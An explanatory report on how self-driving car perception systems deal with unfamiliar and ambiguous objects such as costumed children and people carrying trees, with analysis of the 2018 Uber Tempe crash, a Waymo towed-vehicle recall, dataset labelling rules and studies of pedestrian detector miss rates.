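# Unfamiliar and ambiguous objects in self-driving, and the data needed to handle them

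## What counts as an unfamiliar object to a self-driving car?

An unfamiliar object is a thing on or near the road that appeared rarely or never in the data used to train the car's software. Examples include a person carrying a Christmas tree along the kerb and a child in a Halloween costume. A human driver soon recognises both as pedestrians, but the software learned what pedestrians look like from a limited set of recorded drives, which may not include anyone whose shape is hidden by a tree or changed by a costume.

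For each of them the car has to work out whether there is a person there, how that person will move, and how much room to leave. The answers depend on one another. *Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application for the robotaxi company Zoox, explains that a load takes up extra space and constrains the carrier, who may walk more slowly with a suitcase or be unable to get a stroller over a kerb. A Christmas tree does both, and its branches may also hide most of the person. The costume is less of a problem for its size than for how the child inside it may move. Waymo (2019), the self-driving company that grew out of Google, wrote that its cars drive more conservatively around children because children behave less predictably than adults, but a car can't apply that caution to a child in a costume if its software doesn't detect the child.

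### From sensor readings to a driving path

Engineers have traditionally split driving into stages, each passing its output to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception covers several tasks, which it helps to distinguish when discussing unfamiliar objects.

A self-driving car first has to sense the object. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, provides a three-dimensional outline. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in bad weather. For the person carrying the tree, the cameras might show a mass of green with a pair of shoes under it, the lidar a ragged cone of points, and the radar something moving at walking pace. All of these readings can be accurate, but the software may have difficulty interpreting them.

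Detection groups pixels or lidar points into one object and draws a box around them. Classification then labels the box. A closed-set classifier can only assign labels from a list that engineers fixed before training, and such lists can be short. Waymo's public research dataset, for example, has box labels only for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, though the list inside its cars is presumably longer. A model trained on only those four labels would have to classify the tree carrier as a pedestrian, choose a plainly wrong label, or report no object.

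Tracking links each object's boxes from one moment to the next to form a track, a record of the object's positions over time. The software uses the track to estimate the object's speed and path. Prediction extends the track several seconds into the future, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, and planning uses those forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path for the car. Control turns the car's path into steering, throttle and braking.

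Each stage works from what the previous one passes along, which is often very little. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining these stages, the usual interface carries a few descriptors such as position, velocity and acceleration. Kapse similarly criticizes detectors for typically outputting a box and a class label and dropping the rest of the scene. If the detector boxes the carrier's legs and torso, correctly labels them as a pedestrian, and misses the tree, a planner that receives only the box may leave room for a person but not for the branches. If the detector instead boxes the person and tree together and labels them vegetation, a prediction module that treats vegetation as fixed will forecast that they stay where they are. Labels that keep changing can also be dangerous. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car repeatedly reclassified a woman pushing a bicycle before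 it struck and killed her.

Bagwell and colleagues propose widening the interface so that the system would send on three boxes, one for the person, one for the object and one for the pair. They define a "pedestrian object" as something attached to a person that changes the person's shape and goes where the person takes it. An umbrella or a carried child qualifies, but a dog on a leash does not, because it can choose its own path within the leash's length. A carried tree fits the definition well. The proposal is a patent application, which describes a design but is not evidence of how well it works on the road.

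End-to-end systems merge the stages. In the simplest version, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Kapse describes an early example from 1989, ALVINN, which had no list of objects. It passed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser grid of laser range readings through 29 hidden units to an output layer that encoded how sharply to turn. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies now developing far larger end-to-end networks.

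The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls it overloaded and argues that the systems it covers keep much of their internal structure. They are end-to-end because training shapes their parts around the final driving behaviour. Some methods skip explicit perception and prediction, while others still learn object detection as a side task, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points out.

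Waymo's system combines learned representations with explicit objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned embeddings, long lists of numbers that can carry more information than a label. Training signals run through the whole model, but it also outputs explicit objects, and separate software on board checks each path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that one component still breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects.

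Merging the stages into an end-to-end network removes the narrow interface and the risk of choosing the wrong label, such as "pedestrian." But the car still has to steer clear of the branches, and the network learned how much room to leave from examples of driving. If those examples include nothing like a carried tree, the end-to-end network has the same gap as the staged one, and engineers may have a harder time finding it because there is no intermediate label to inspect.

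### What the training data contain

A model's training distribution is the statistical pattern of which things appear in its training data, how often, with what appearance and in what settings. The term "out-of-distribution object" covers any object, appearance or combination that is absent or nearly absent from that data.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, represents training examples as dots on a sheet of paper. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A new point, A, falls between the clusters and might represent a damp road after the rain has stopped. The model has too few examples there and may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response is somewhere in between. Another new point, B, lies far outside both clusters and might represent a frozen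 or flooded road, for which the model has no basis for any response.

Koopman offers this two-dimensional picture as an aid to intuition, and real driving data have many more dimensions. The picture still applies reasonably well to objects. The person carrying a tree resembles point A, between people and vegetation, and the danger is that the software recognizes only one of the two. An elephant on the road is more like point B.

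Some objects belong to ordinary traffic but are so rare that a finite collection of recordings misses them. Koopman expects driving to have a heavy tail, or long tail, meaning a very large number of different events that are individually rare but together too frequent to ignore.

People in the industry call such events "edge cases", though they do not agree on what the term means. Jeremy Carlson, an S&P Global Mobility analyst interviewed by Tech Brew (2026), uses it for odd or unique examples that are unlikely to come up in regular driving. By that definition, Waymo's trouble with school buses is not an edge case, because school buses are common. Koopman defines an edge case as a situation that is under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Heavy parkas in summer qualify if the training data included them only in winter, and so do high-visibility vests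 if the data collection avoided construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

A Carnegie Mellon thesis by Peri (2026) also supports separating "rare in the data" from "strange to people". Peri writes that earlier work has nearly solved three-dimensional detection for a few common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, while many rare classes remain difficult. One of his examples of a rare class is the stroller, an object familiar to human drivers.

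Koopman goes a step further, and here his definition becomes awkward. He holds that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. That makes the term hard to use in advance, since the mistake itself is then the proof that the data fell short. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer a definition that does not wait for the mistake. They call a new observation x with correct label y a "corner case", a close relative of "edge case", if and only if

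P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. The formula ties the concept to a particular dataset, which lists of examples fail to do. One published list, they note, counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have automated systems that operate exclusively in traffic jams. It follows as well that a corner case stops being one when engineers add examples of it to the training set. (Whether the model then handles it correctly is another matter.) The weak spot is practical: nobody can simply read off the probability of a camera image, so engineers have to estimate it with yet another model.

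### Three kinds of novelty

The elephant, the costume and the carried tree can all be out-of-distribution, but they are new in different respects.

An elephant is a new kind of object to a closed-set classifier whose list has no entry for large animals. The classifier cannot label it correctly, however good its view. Waymo (2026) showed simulated encounters with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a car-sized tumbleweed when it presented software that generates artificial driving scenes. Image researchers often use "anomaly" to mean a new kind of object, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a lion in the driving lane.

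A costume changes how a familiar kind of object looks. The correct label, pedestrian, is on the system's list, but the cues that normally lead to it are missing or covered. How much this matters depends on the costume. A cape leaves the face, legs and gait visible, but an inflatable dinosaur suit also changes the person's outline, so lidar may help less than hoped.

The carried tree is a new combination of familiar things. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew a similar example, a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Existing classifications don't quite cover the carried tree. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) has a category for known objects in unusual locations, such as a tree in the middle of the street. Huang and colleagues prefer to call a fallen tree an obstacle rather than an anomaly, because vegetation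 is a known class and only the tree's position is unusual. Both examples are stationary trees, whereas the carried tree moves at walking pace and has a person inside it.

A person carrying a tree is also somewhat hard to place in Schmidt and colleagues' scheme. They divide corner cases into semantic ones, where the label is nearly absent from the training data, and co-variate ones, where the whole image differs from the training data, as in fog. Here both labels are common and the street looks normal, so only the patch of image where the person and tree overlap is new. The case meets their general definition of a corner case but, on a strict reading, neither of the narrower ones. They would presumably call it semantic, since they allow a semantic corner case to be an unknown variant of a known category.

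A combination can be new even when every part of it is common, because a model that learns from examples of the parts also learns what usually accompanies them. In ordinary recordings, trees are rooted at the roadside, and pedestrians have a narrow upright outline with visible legs. A model can learn both patterns thoroughly and still have no guidance for a case that breaks both at once.

Koopman's example involves a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set will contain. In one scene, a person rests a hand on a stop sign fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a loose pole with a stop sign on it, and the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The essential difference is whether the pole is in the ground. A high-visibility vest,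 visible roadworks or a detailed map might help the car tell the scenes apart, but the vest may be missing, the roadworks may be round the corner, and the map may be imperfect.

The carried tree changes how much space the pedestrian takes up and perhaps how the pedestrian moves. Koopman's scenes are harder in one respect, because the loose pole changes what the car is supposed to do, while the objects may look nearly the same. A system could detect and label all three correctly and still drive off too early. Similar trouble arises with a school crossing guard, whose stop paddle counts when extended but not when it hangs loosely at the guard's side, and with a student wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign.

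Olson told Tech Brew that all self-driving systems struggle to some extent with sights like the disco ball, but that general-purpose vision algorithms do "a pretty good job" with them. He said cases that depend on human behaviour are trickier. If he is right, recognising the tree carrier is the easier part of the problem. He gave no figures, though, and he was arguing for cars that reason rather than memorise.

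### Google's costumed children

In the week of Halloween 2015, Google's self-driving project asked children in costume who were visiting the company's headquarters with their families to hang out around its parked cars. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) says this was to give the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children "even when they're in odd costumes". Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* reported dozens of trick-or-treaters and a Google fleet of 48 cars.

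Google connected the exercise to a rule that its software follows. Children may dart across the road, and parked cars easily hide them, so the software drives more cautiously when the sensors detect a child nearby, "costumed or not", as Fortune (2015) also reported. This caution depended on detecting the child first, which a costume could make harder. Google gave no detection rates from before or after the exercise, and a few dozen costumes seen from parked cars cover very little of what children wear. The exercise was a sensible, inexpensive way to collect some missing examples, but there is little evidence that it did more.

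By 2019 Waymo was also describing how its cars could respond to something without first labeling it correctly. The company wrote that when a car comes across something like a group of people in dinosaur costumes dancing on a corner, the system detects that something strange is going on and proceeds more cautiously. Both accounts come from the developer and are now several years old. In February 2026 Waymo showed a simulated pedestrian in a T-rex suit.

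## What goes wrong when an object fits several classes?

If an object resembles several of the classes on a closed-set classifier's list, as a person carrying a Christmas tree does, the classifier may not give any label a high score, and a slight change of view can change which label scores highest. The software uses the label to predict how the object is likely to move, so the ambiguity can affect that prediction too.

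### How a detector scores its labels

For each candidate object, the classifier computes one raw score per label. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Here z_k is the raw score for label k, and n is the number of labels. In an invented example with three labels, the tree carrier gets raw scores of 1.31 for pedestrian, 1.19 for "other" and 1.00 for cyclist. Softmax turns these into 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, no label passes. Depending on the design, the software then passes the candidate on as an unknown object or discards it, even though the lidar has measured something at the kerb.

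The scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" add up to 0.66, and both labels mean a person is present, but the threshold tests each label separately. Engineers could add the two scores together before applying the threshold. They could also lower the threshold to 0.35, which would let "pedestrian" through, along with more false detections of shadows and blowing plastic bags. A car that brakes hard for those risks being hit from behind.

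Softmax scores compete, since one label's share can rise only if another's falls. Many detectors instead score each label independently, with a function called a sigmoid:

s(k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

With independent scoring, the same raw scores give 0.79 for pedestrian, 0.77 for "other" and 0.73 for cyclist, and all three pass. If every raw score were 5 lower, as if the evidence for every label were weak, softmax would give the same answer, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. The independent scores would all fall to about 0.02. Softmax therefore cannot distinguish an object that strongly resembles three classes from one that resembles none. Independent scores can, but they leave the software with three acceptable labels for one object. A cut-off of 0.5 is also common for independent scores. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025),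 a paper on outlining objects according to written rules, uses it to decide which proposed image regions to keep.

A detector also tends to propose several boxes for the same object. A standard clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it too much, then repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one box surrounds the tree carrier's legs and torso, and a larger one surrounds the person and the tree. If the small box fills 60% of the large one, their overlap is 0.6, so a limit of 0.5 leaves only the higher-scoring box. If the small box scores higher, the branches disappear from the output. If the small box fills only 40% of the large one, both survive and the planner receives two objects for one pedestrian with a tree. Some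 detectors run this step separately for each class, so a "pedestrian" box and a "cyclist" box can both survive however much they overlap.

Other sensors can resolve some of these ambiguities. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* describes an older case from Cognata, a simulation company, in which camera software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. Lidar would have shown a flat surface. Lidar helps less with the carried tree, because its three-dimensional outline mixes person and vegetation.

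The scores also change from moment to moment as the person turns or a branch swings across their legs. In the softmax example, a shift of 0.03 from pedestrian to "other" is enough to reverse their order. Software that takes the top label would then switch labels, and it might switch back a tenth of a second later, which engineers call flicker. Averaging the scores over several frames reduces flicker, but the software then takes longer to correct a label that was wrong from the start.

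### What the label decides

In an example from Waymo (2019), a car recognises a cyclist and predicts that the rider will leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer. If the car had labelled the cyclist as a fixed object, it would have had no basis for that prediction.

For the tree carrier, the three labels lead to different forecasts. If the software assumes a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it will predict that a pedestrian moves about 4 metres in three seconds, possibly into the road. It will predict that a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second moves 15 metres along the lane in the same time. If it treats "other" objects as fixed, it will predict no movement. The label can also determine how much room the car leaves, since a planner may keep a wider margin around a person than around a bin.

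Right of way depends on the label too, and sometimes on a finer distinction than the list of classes provides. Most schemes label a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian, but a car that treats the officer like any other pedestrian may set off as soon as its path is clear. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Whatever its cause in the software, the second fault shows that detecting a person is not enough to determine how the car should respond.

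### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator was on board to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels and predicted paths that the software produced in the last seconds before the crash.

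Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the class determined what goal, if any, it assigned to the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, but the software could still project a path from their measured velocity if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

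The software predicted an object's path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using that history, so it treated a person who had been crossing the road for several seconds as if they had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
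| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

The NTSB's text gives "other" as the first label in this sequence, while its table lists a radar detection as "vehicle" 0.4 seconds earlier. According to both, the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

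Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the pedestrian would be outside the SUV's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, assuming she would stay where she was. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the manoeuvre was no longer possible. The SUV had already slowed from 45 to 43 mph, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

At this point the software detected an emergency but did not brake. Uber had worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres, so its engineers had added "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the system held back planned braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. In that situation it was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually, rather than brake fully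 to reduce the force of the collision. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### How much of it was a labelling failure?

The ambiguity was fairly ordinary, since a person pushing a bicycle partly resembles a cyclist in outline, and "bicycle" was accurate for part of what the lidar measured. NTSB investigators traced the labels but not the training data behind them, so it is unclear how many examples of people pushing bicycles the classifier had been trained on.

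The changing labels were so dangerous because the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the label. Herzberg was in the middle of the two left-turn lanes when the radar first detected her, and her successive positions led across the road towards the SUV. A forecast based on those positions would probably have put her in the SUV's lane well before the last 1.2 seconds. But the system relabelled her several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions.

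Stable labels alone might not have been enough, though. The software kept the label "vehicle" at 3.9 seconds, and "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds, long enough to use a little of her movement history. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. More than a few tenths of a second of history might have corrected the forecast, but the goals attached to those two classes biased it towards the wrong path.

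It is unclear exactly how the crosswalk rule affected classification. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. In describing the software, the NTSB said only that pedestrians away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal. But in its account of the crash, it said the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Either way, Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross elsewhere, which is an error about ordinary human behaviour and has little to do with unusual objects.

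The recorded speeds show roughly how the lost time affected the car's ability to stop. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, and ignoring any mechanical delay, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The SUV had roughly 48 metres left at 2.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres, and its brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. So the errors in labelling and prediction used up the time in which the car could have stopped. Action suppression then removed a later and smaller chance to slow down before hitting her.

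Two other safeguards were missing. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software drove, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. According to IEEE Spectrum, the operator had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds before the collision and was probably streaming a television show. When police re-enacted the scene at the same time of night, the driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away. Five months before the collision, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

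### Uber's fix

Uber resumed public-road testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's previous positions when its label changed. The software predicted paths from both the current class and the full history. It also dropped action suppression, braked to soften collisions it could not prevent, and let the braking force build four times as fast. Uber also stopped turning off Volvo's emergency braking.

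At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software to see what difference the changes would have made. Uber reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It said the software also predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

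The simulation supports the updated software as a whole but does not show how much keeping the history helped. The updated software labeled the object correctly early on, so it was not tested on the long run of changing labels that the old software had failed to handle. Feeding the original labels into the new prediction code would have been a more informative test. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. The company told investigators that removing action suppression had not produced more false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

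This software dates from 2018, and cars now in service may not drop an object's history in the same way. The weakness is still possible in any design whose forecasts depend heavily on a single changeable label. Systems that pass richer learned representations between their parts have less need to rely on such a label.

### A pickup truck facing the wrong way

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

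According to the filing quoted in Insurance Journal (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup it was towing sat at an angle behind it, partly in the travel lane to the right. Waymo concluded that its software had incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

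Waymo did not publish the incorrect prediction, but the pickup's unusual motion could explain it. A pickup normally travels in the direction it faces, or reverses slowly. This one moved at traffic speed, tail first and at an angle, because another vehicle was pulling it. Both vehicles were familiar, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the software mislabelled either of them. If it labelled the pickup correctly, the error came from expecting it to move as pickups normally do.

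Waymo sent out corrected software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall the following month, covering 444 vehicles. The defect concerned how the two vehicles were joined. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the form manufacturers use to describe a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, warned that a collision could occur if a vehicle running the earlier software encountered "a combination of vehicles in such a configuration" in its path.

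Two minor collisions with one pickup are too few to show how often this happens. Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver, and the company called the scenario rare. But the second collision illustrates that cars running the same software share its weaknesses, so a combination that one car misjudges is one the next car may misjudge too. In June 2026, Geo News (2026) still listed the towed-vehicle recall among Waymo's past recalls, but the company's newer ones concerned flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

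### Where annotators draw the box

Detectors learn where an object begins and ends from boxes that human annotators draw. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes Waymo's public research dataset, in which each object gets one upright three-dimensional box and a tracking number. Three values give the box's centre, three give its size and one gives its heading. These seven values cannot record that one object is carrying or pulling another. The towed pickup would have had a valid box whose heading pointed away from its direction of travel.

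Under Waymo's written instructions, annotators draw a single box around a pedestrian and any small item they are carrying, such as an umbrella, a handbag or a sign, if the item is under 2 metres. The box covers only the person if the item is larger or if the person is pushing a bicycle or a shopping cart. *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces these rules, so researchers were still working with them in September 2026.

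Many living-room Christmas trees are close to 2 metres tall. When a pedestrian carries one, Waymo's rules include it in the pedestrian's box if it is 1.9 metres tall but not if it is 2.1 metres, although both need about the same clearance from a passing car. The dataset has no box class for vegetation, so the larger tree gets no box, and a detector trained on such examples learns to leave it out.

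Another labelling instruction affects both the tree and the costume. If annotators cannot tell from the camera image whether something is a pedestrian, they leave it unlabelled. This is a sensible way to avoid guesses, but a person almost completely hidden by branches, or inside a convincing dinosaur suit, may then enter the training data as background, which trains the detector to predict that nobody is there.

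*Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* found that Waymo's annotators often break the company's own labelling guidelines, and its researchers had to pick out 101 compliant images by hand for their tests. Their software, built on a Google model that can read the guidelines, also made mistakes. In one image, it left out a handheld umbrella because it wrongly applied the exclusion for objects over 2 metres.

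Other datasets have different rules for carried objects. Annotators for the *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024) include whatever a pedestrian is carrying in the pedestrian's box, with no stated size limit. If two people carry the same object, only one person's box includes it. For two people carrying a long tree, this would produce one very large pedestrian box overlapping one of normal size, and non-maximum suppression can mishandle such overlaps. *MOT16* (2016), an older benchmark for tracking people in video, leaves a carried bag outside the box. It also allows several boxes for an occluding object such as a tree with branches, because a single box would be mostly empty space.

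An object's class can depend on the labelling rules, as with a pushed bicycle, the object in the Tempe crash. *InfraParis* (2023) counts people pushing bicycles as persons and people riding them as riders. Under the instructions for a labelling program called *3D Bounding Box Annotation Tool*, annotators include a rider in the bicycle's box but exclude a pedestrian standing next to it. They also label mannequins as pedestrians, whereas Waymo's rules leave mannequins unlabelled. Combining datasets without reconciling such rules would train a model on contradictory labels.

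Even with written definitions, people disagree about where objects end. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a large collection of general photographs, annotators had to draw the smallest box containing all visible parts of an object. This didn't settle whether a strap is part of a camera, and in some parts of the world annotators included the whole arm when boxing a hand. Two example boxes were eventually drawn for each of the 600 classes.

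Some datasets record the combination. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) has a separate label, "Pedestrian with Object", for cases like a person pushing a stroller. The label indicates to a planner that the shape and movement may be unusual, but a person with a stroller and a person with a Christmas tree would presumably both get it. *D²-City* (2019) gives a bicycle and its rider separate boxes and links them with a shared group number. Linking a person and a tree this way would record the size of each and that they move together, much as the three boxes in Zoox's patent application would.

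Recording such details helps only if training uses them. Annotators for *nuScenes* (2020), another widely used driving dataset, used 23 classes, including strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices such as scooters. Its detection challenge has a shorter list that marks all three as "void", so finding them doesn't improve a detector's score. *MMHU* (2025), a benchmark of pedestrian behaviour, labels whether a person in a bounding box is carrying items, separately from the person's class. The label is only yes or no, so a planner could use it to allow for a load but not to work out how far the branches stick out.

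## How often do detectors miss unusual people and objects?

A detector's miss rate is the share of labelled people or objects for which it produces no matching box. Researchers usually count a box as a match if it overlaps the annotator's box by at least half. Carmakers don't publicise details of their pedestrian detection software (TNW, *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds*, 2023). Most available figures therefore come from research models run on recorded images, and a few come from track tests of ordinary cars.

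### Clothing and automatic braking

The best evidence on clothing concerns automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature that brakes if the driver doesn't. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests in which a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester were driven at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. All three cars used forward-facing cameras for the braking system, and two also used radar.

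The researchers, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tried four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, and black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53. Kidd and Spivey don't split the hits by clothing, but the Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips, and the Mazda never slowed for the strips, so all of those runs ended in hits. The table gives the average speed reduction for these two cars with low-beam headlights, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

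| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Strips on the joints help human drivers because they move in a pattern that drivers recognise as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have detected a set of separate segments and no complete human form. They could observe only the cars' behaviour, so they could not check this. If they are right, the result may also apply to costumes, since many break up the outline of a body.

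Bright clothing sometimes helped. Under street lighting, the Honda did best with white clothes, and the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes until the lighting reached 20 lux. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, so the failures were specific to certain systems and are avoidable with 2023 hardware.

The Honda's result is awkward for safety ratings, because the car had earned the second-best grade, "advanced", in IIHS's regular night-time test. The dummy in that test always wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey worry that a standard dummy encourages carmakers to design for its appearance. Honda's response to road.cc gives their concern some support, because the company called this testing "non-standard" when it said it would analyse the results.

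The samples are small. The researchers stopped testing a condition after two runs in a row with almost no slowing, so each zero in the table probably rests on about four runs, two from each side of the road. They put the strips on black clothing, but road workers wear them on fluorescent material, which may preserve the body's outline better. The tested systems assist a driver who is supposed to be watching, whereas a robotaxi uses different software and often has lidar, which would also measure the dummy's shape. The tests show that clothing can cause a production system that otherwise responds to people to miss them, but they don't give a miss rate for any robotaxi.

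The perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing may have failed for a different reason. As Koopman describes it, a system trained without yellow raincoats classifies anything yellow as a road sign. He doesn't name the system or give a miss rate.

### Children and partly hidden people

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets, after labelling the people in them by age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The researchers only counted people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view, so these were fairly easy cases.

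Miss rates varied widely among the eight detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a fivefold difference. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. The better detectors were therefore much better at finding adults but still missed about a quarter of the children. Those misses would barely affect an overall accuracy score, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children.

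Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. Children fill smaller boxes, which give a detector less information, and the people the detectors missed tended to have small boxes. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, gave TNW another explanation, that the training images are skewed towards adults. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would help separate the two explanations. In a simulation described in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), fog always impaired the detection of child-sized figures, while gender and skin tone made little difference, which fits the size explanation. The researchers could not measure the effect of clothing because they had no data on the same person in different outfits.

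At night the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, though the figure for children rests on only about 70 of them. The age gap itself looks solid. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and dataset, and it stayed at about 20 percentage points when the researchers revised the paper. (The skin-tone gap did not. TNW reported 7.5% from the first version, and the revised average is under half a point.)

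These are open research models from 2023 or earlier. Zhang told TNW she was confident that carmakers' systems have the same problems, which TNW attributed to carmakers typically building on the same open-source software. That is plausible for some driver-assistance systems and much less certain for a robotaxi company that trains its own models on its own recordings, but nobody tested either kind of system.

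*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. The detectors, which included three versions of the general-purpose YOLOv12 from 2025, were more likely to miss people whose legs were parallel, whose arms were straight, or who were side-on to the camera. The last is worrying because a person crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it.

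Miss rates rose more when a person's legs were hidden than when the head or upper body was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the comparison, the miss rate at a score threshold of 0.5 was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. The difference for the right shoulder was 7.6 points. A person with a hidden knee often has a hidden hip and ankle as well, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint.

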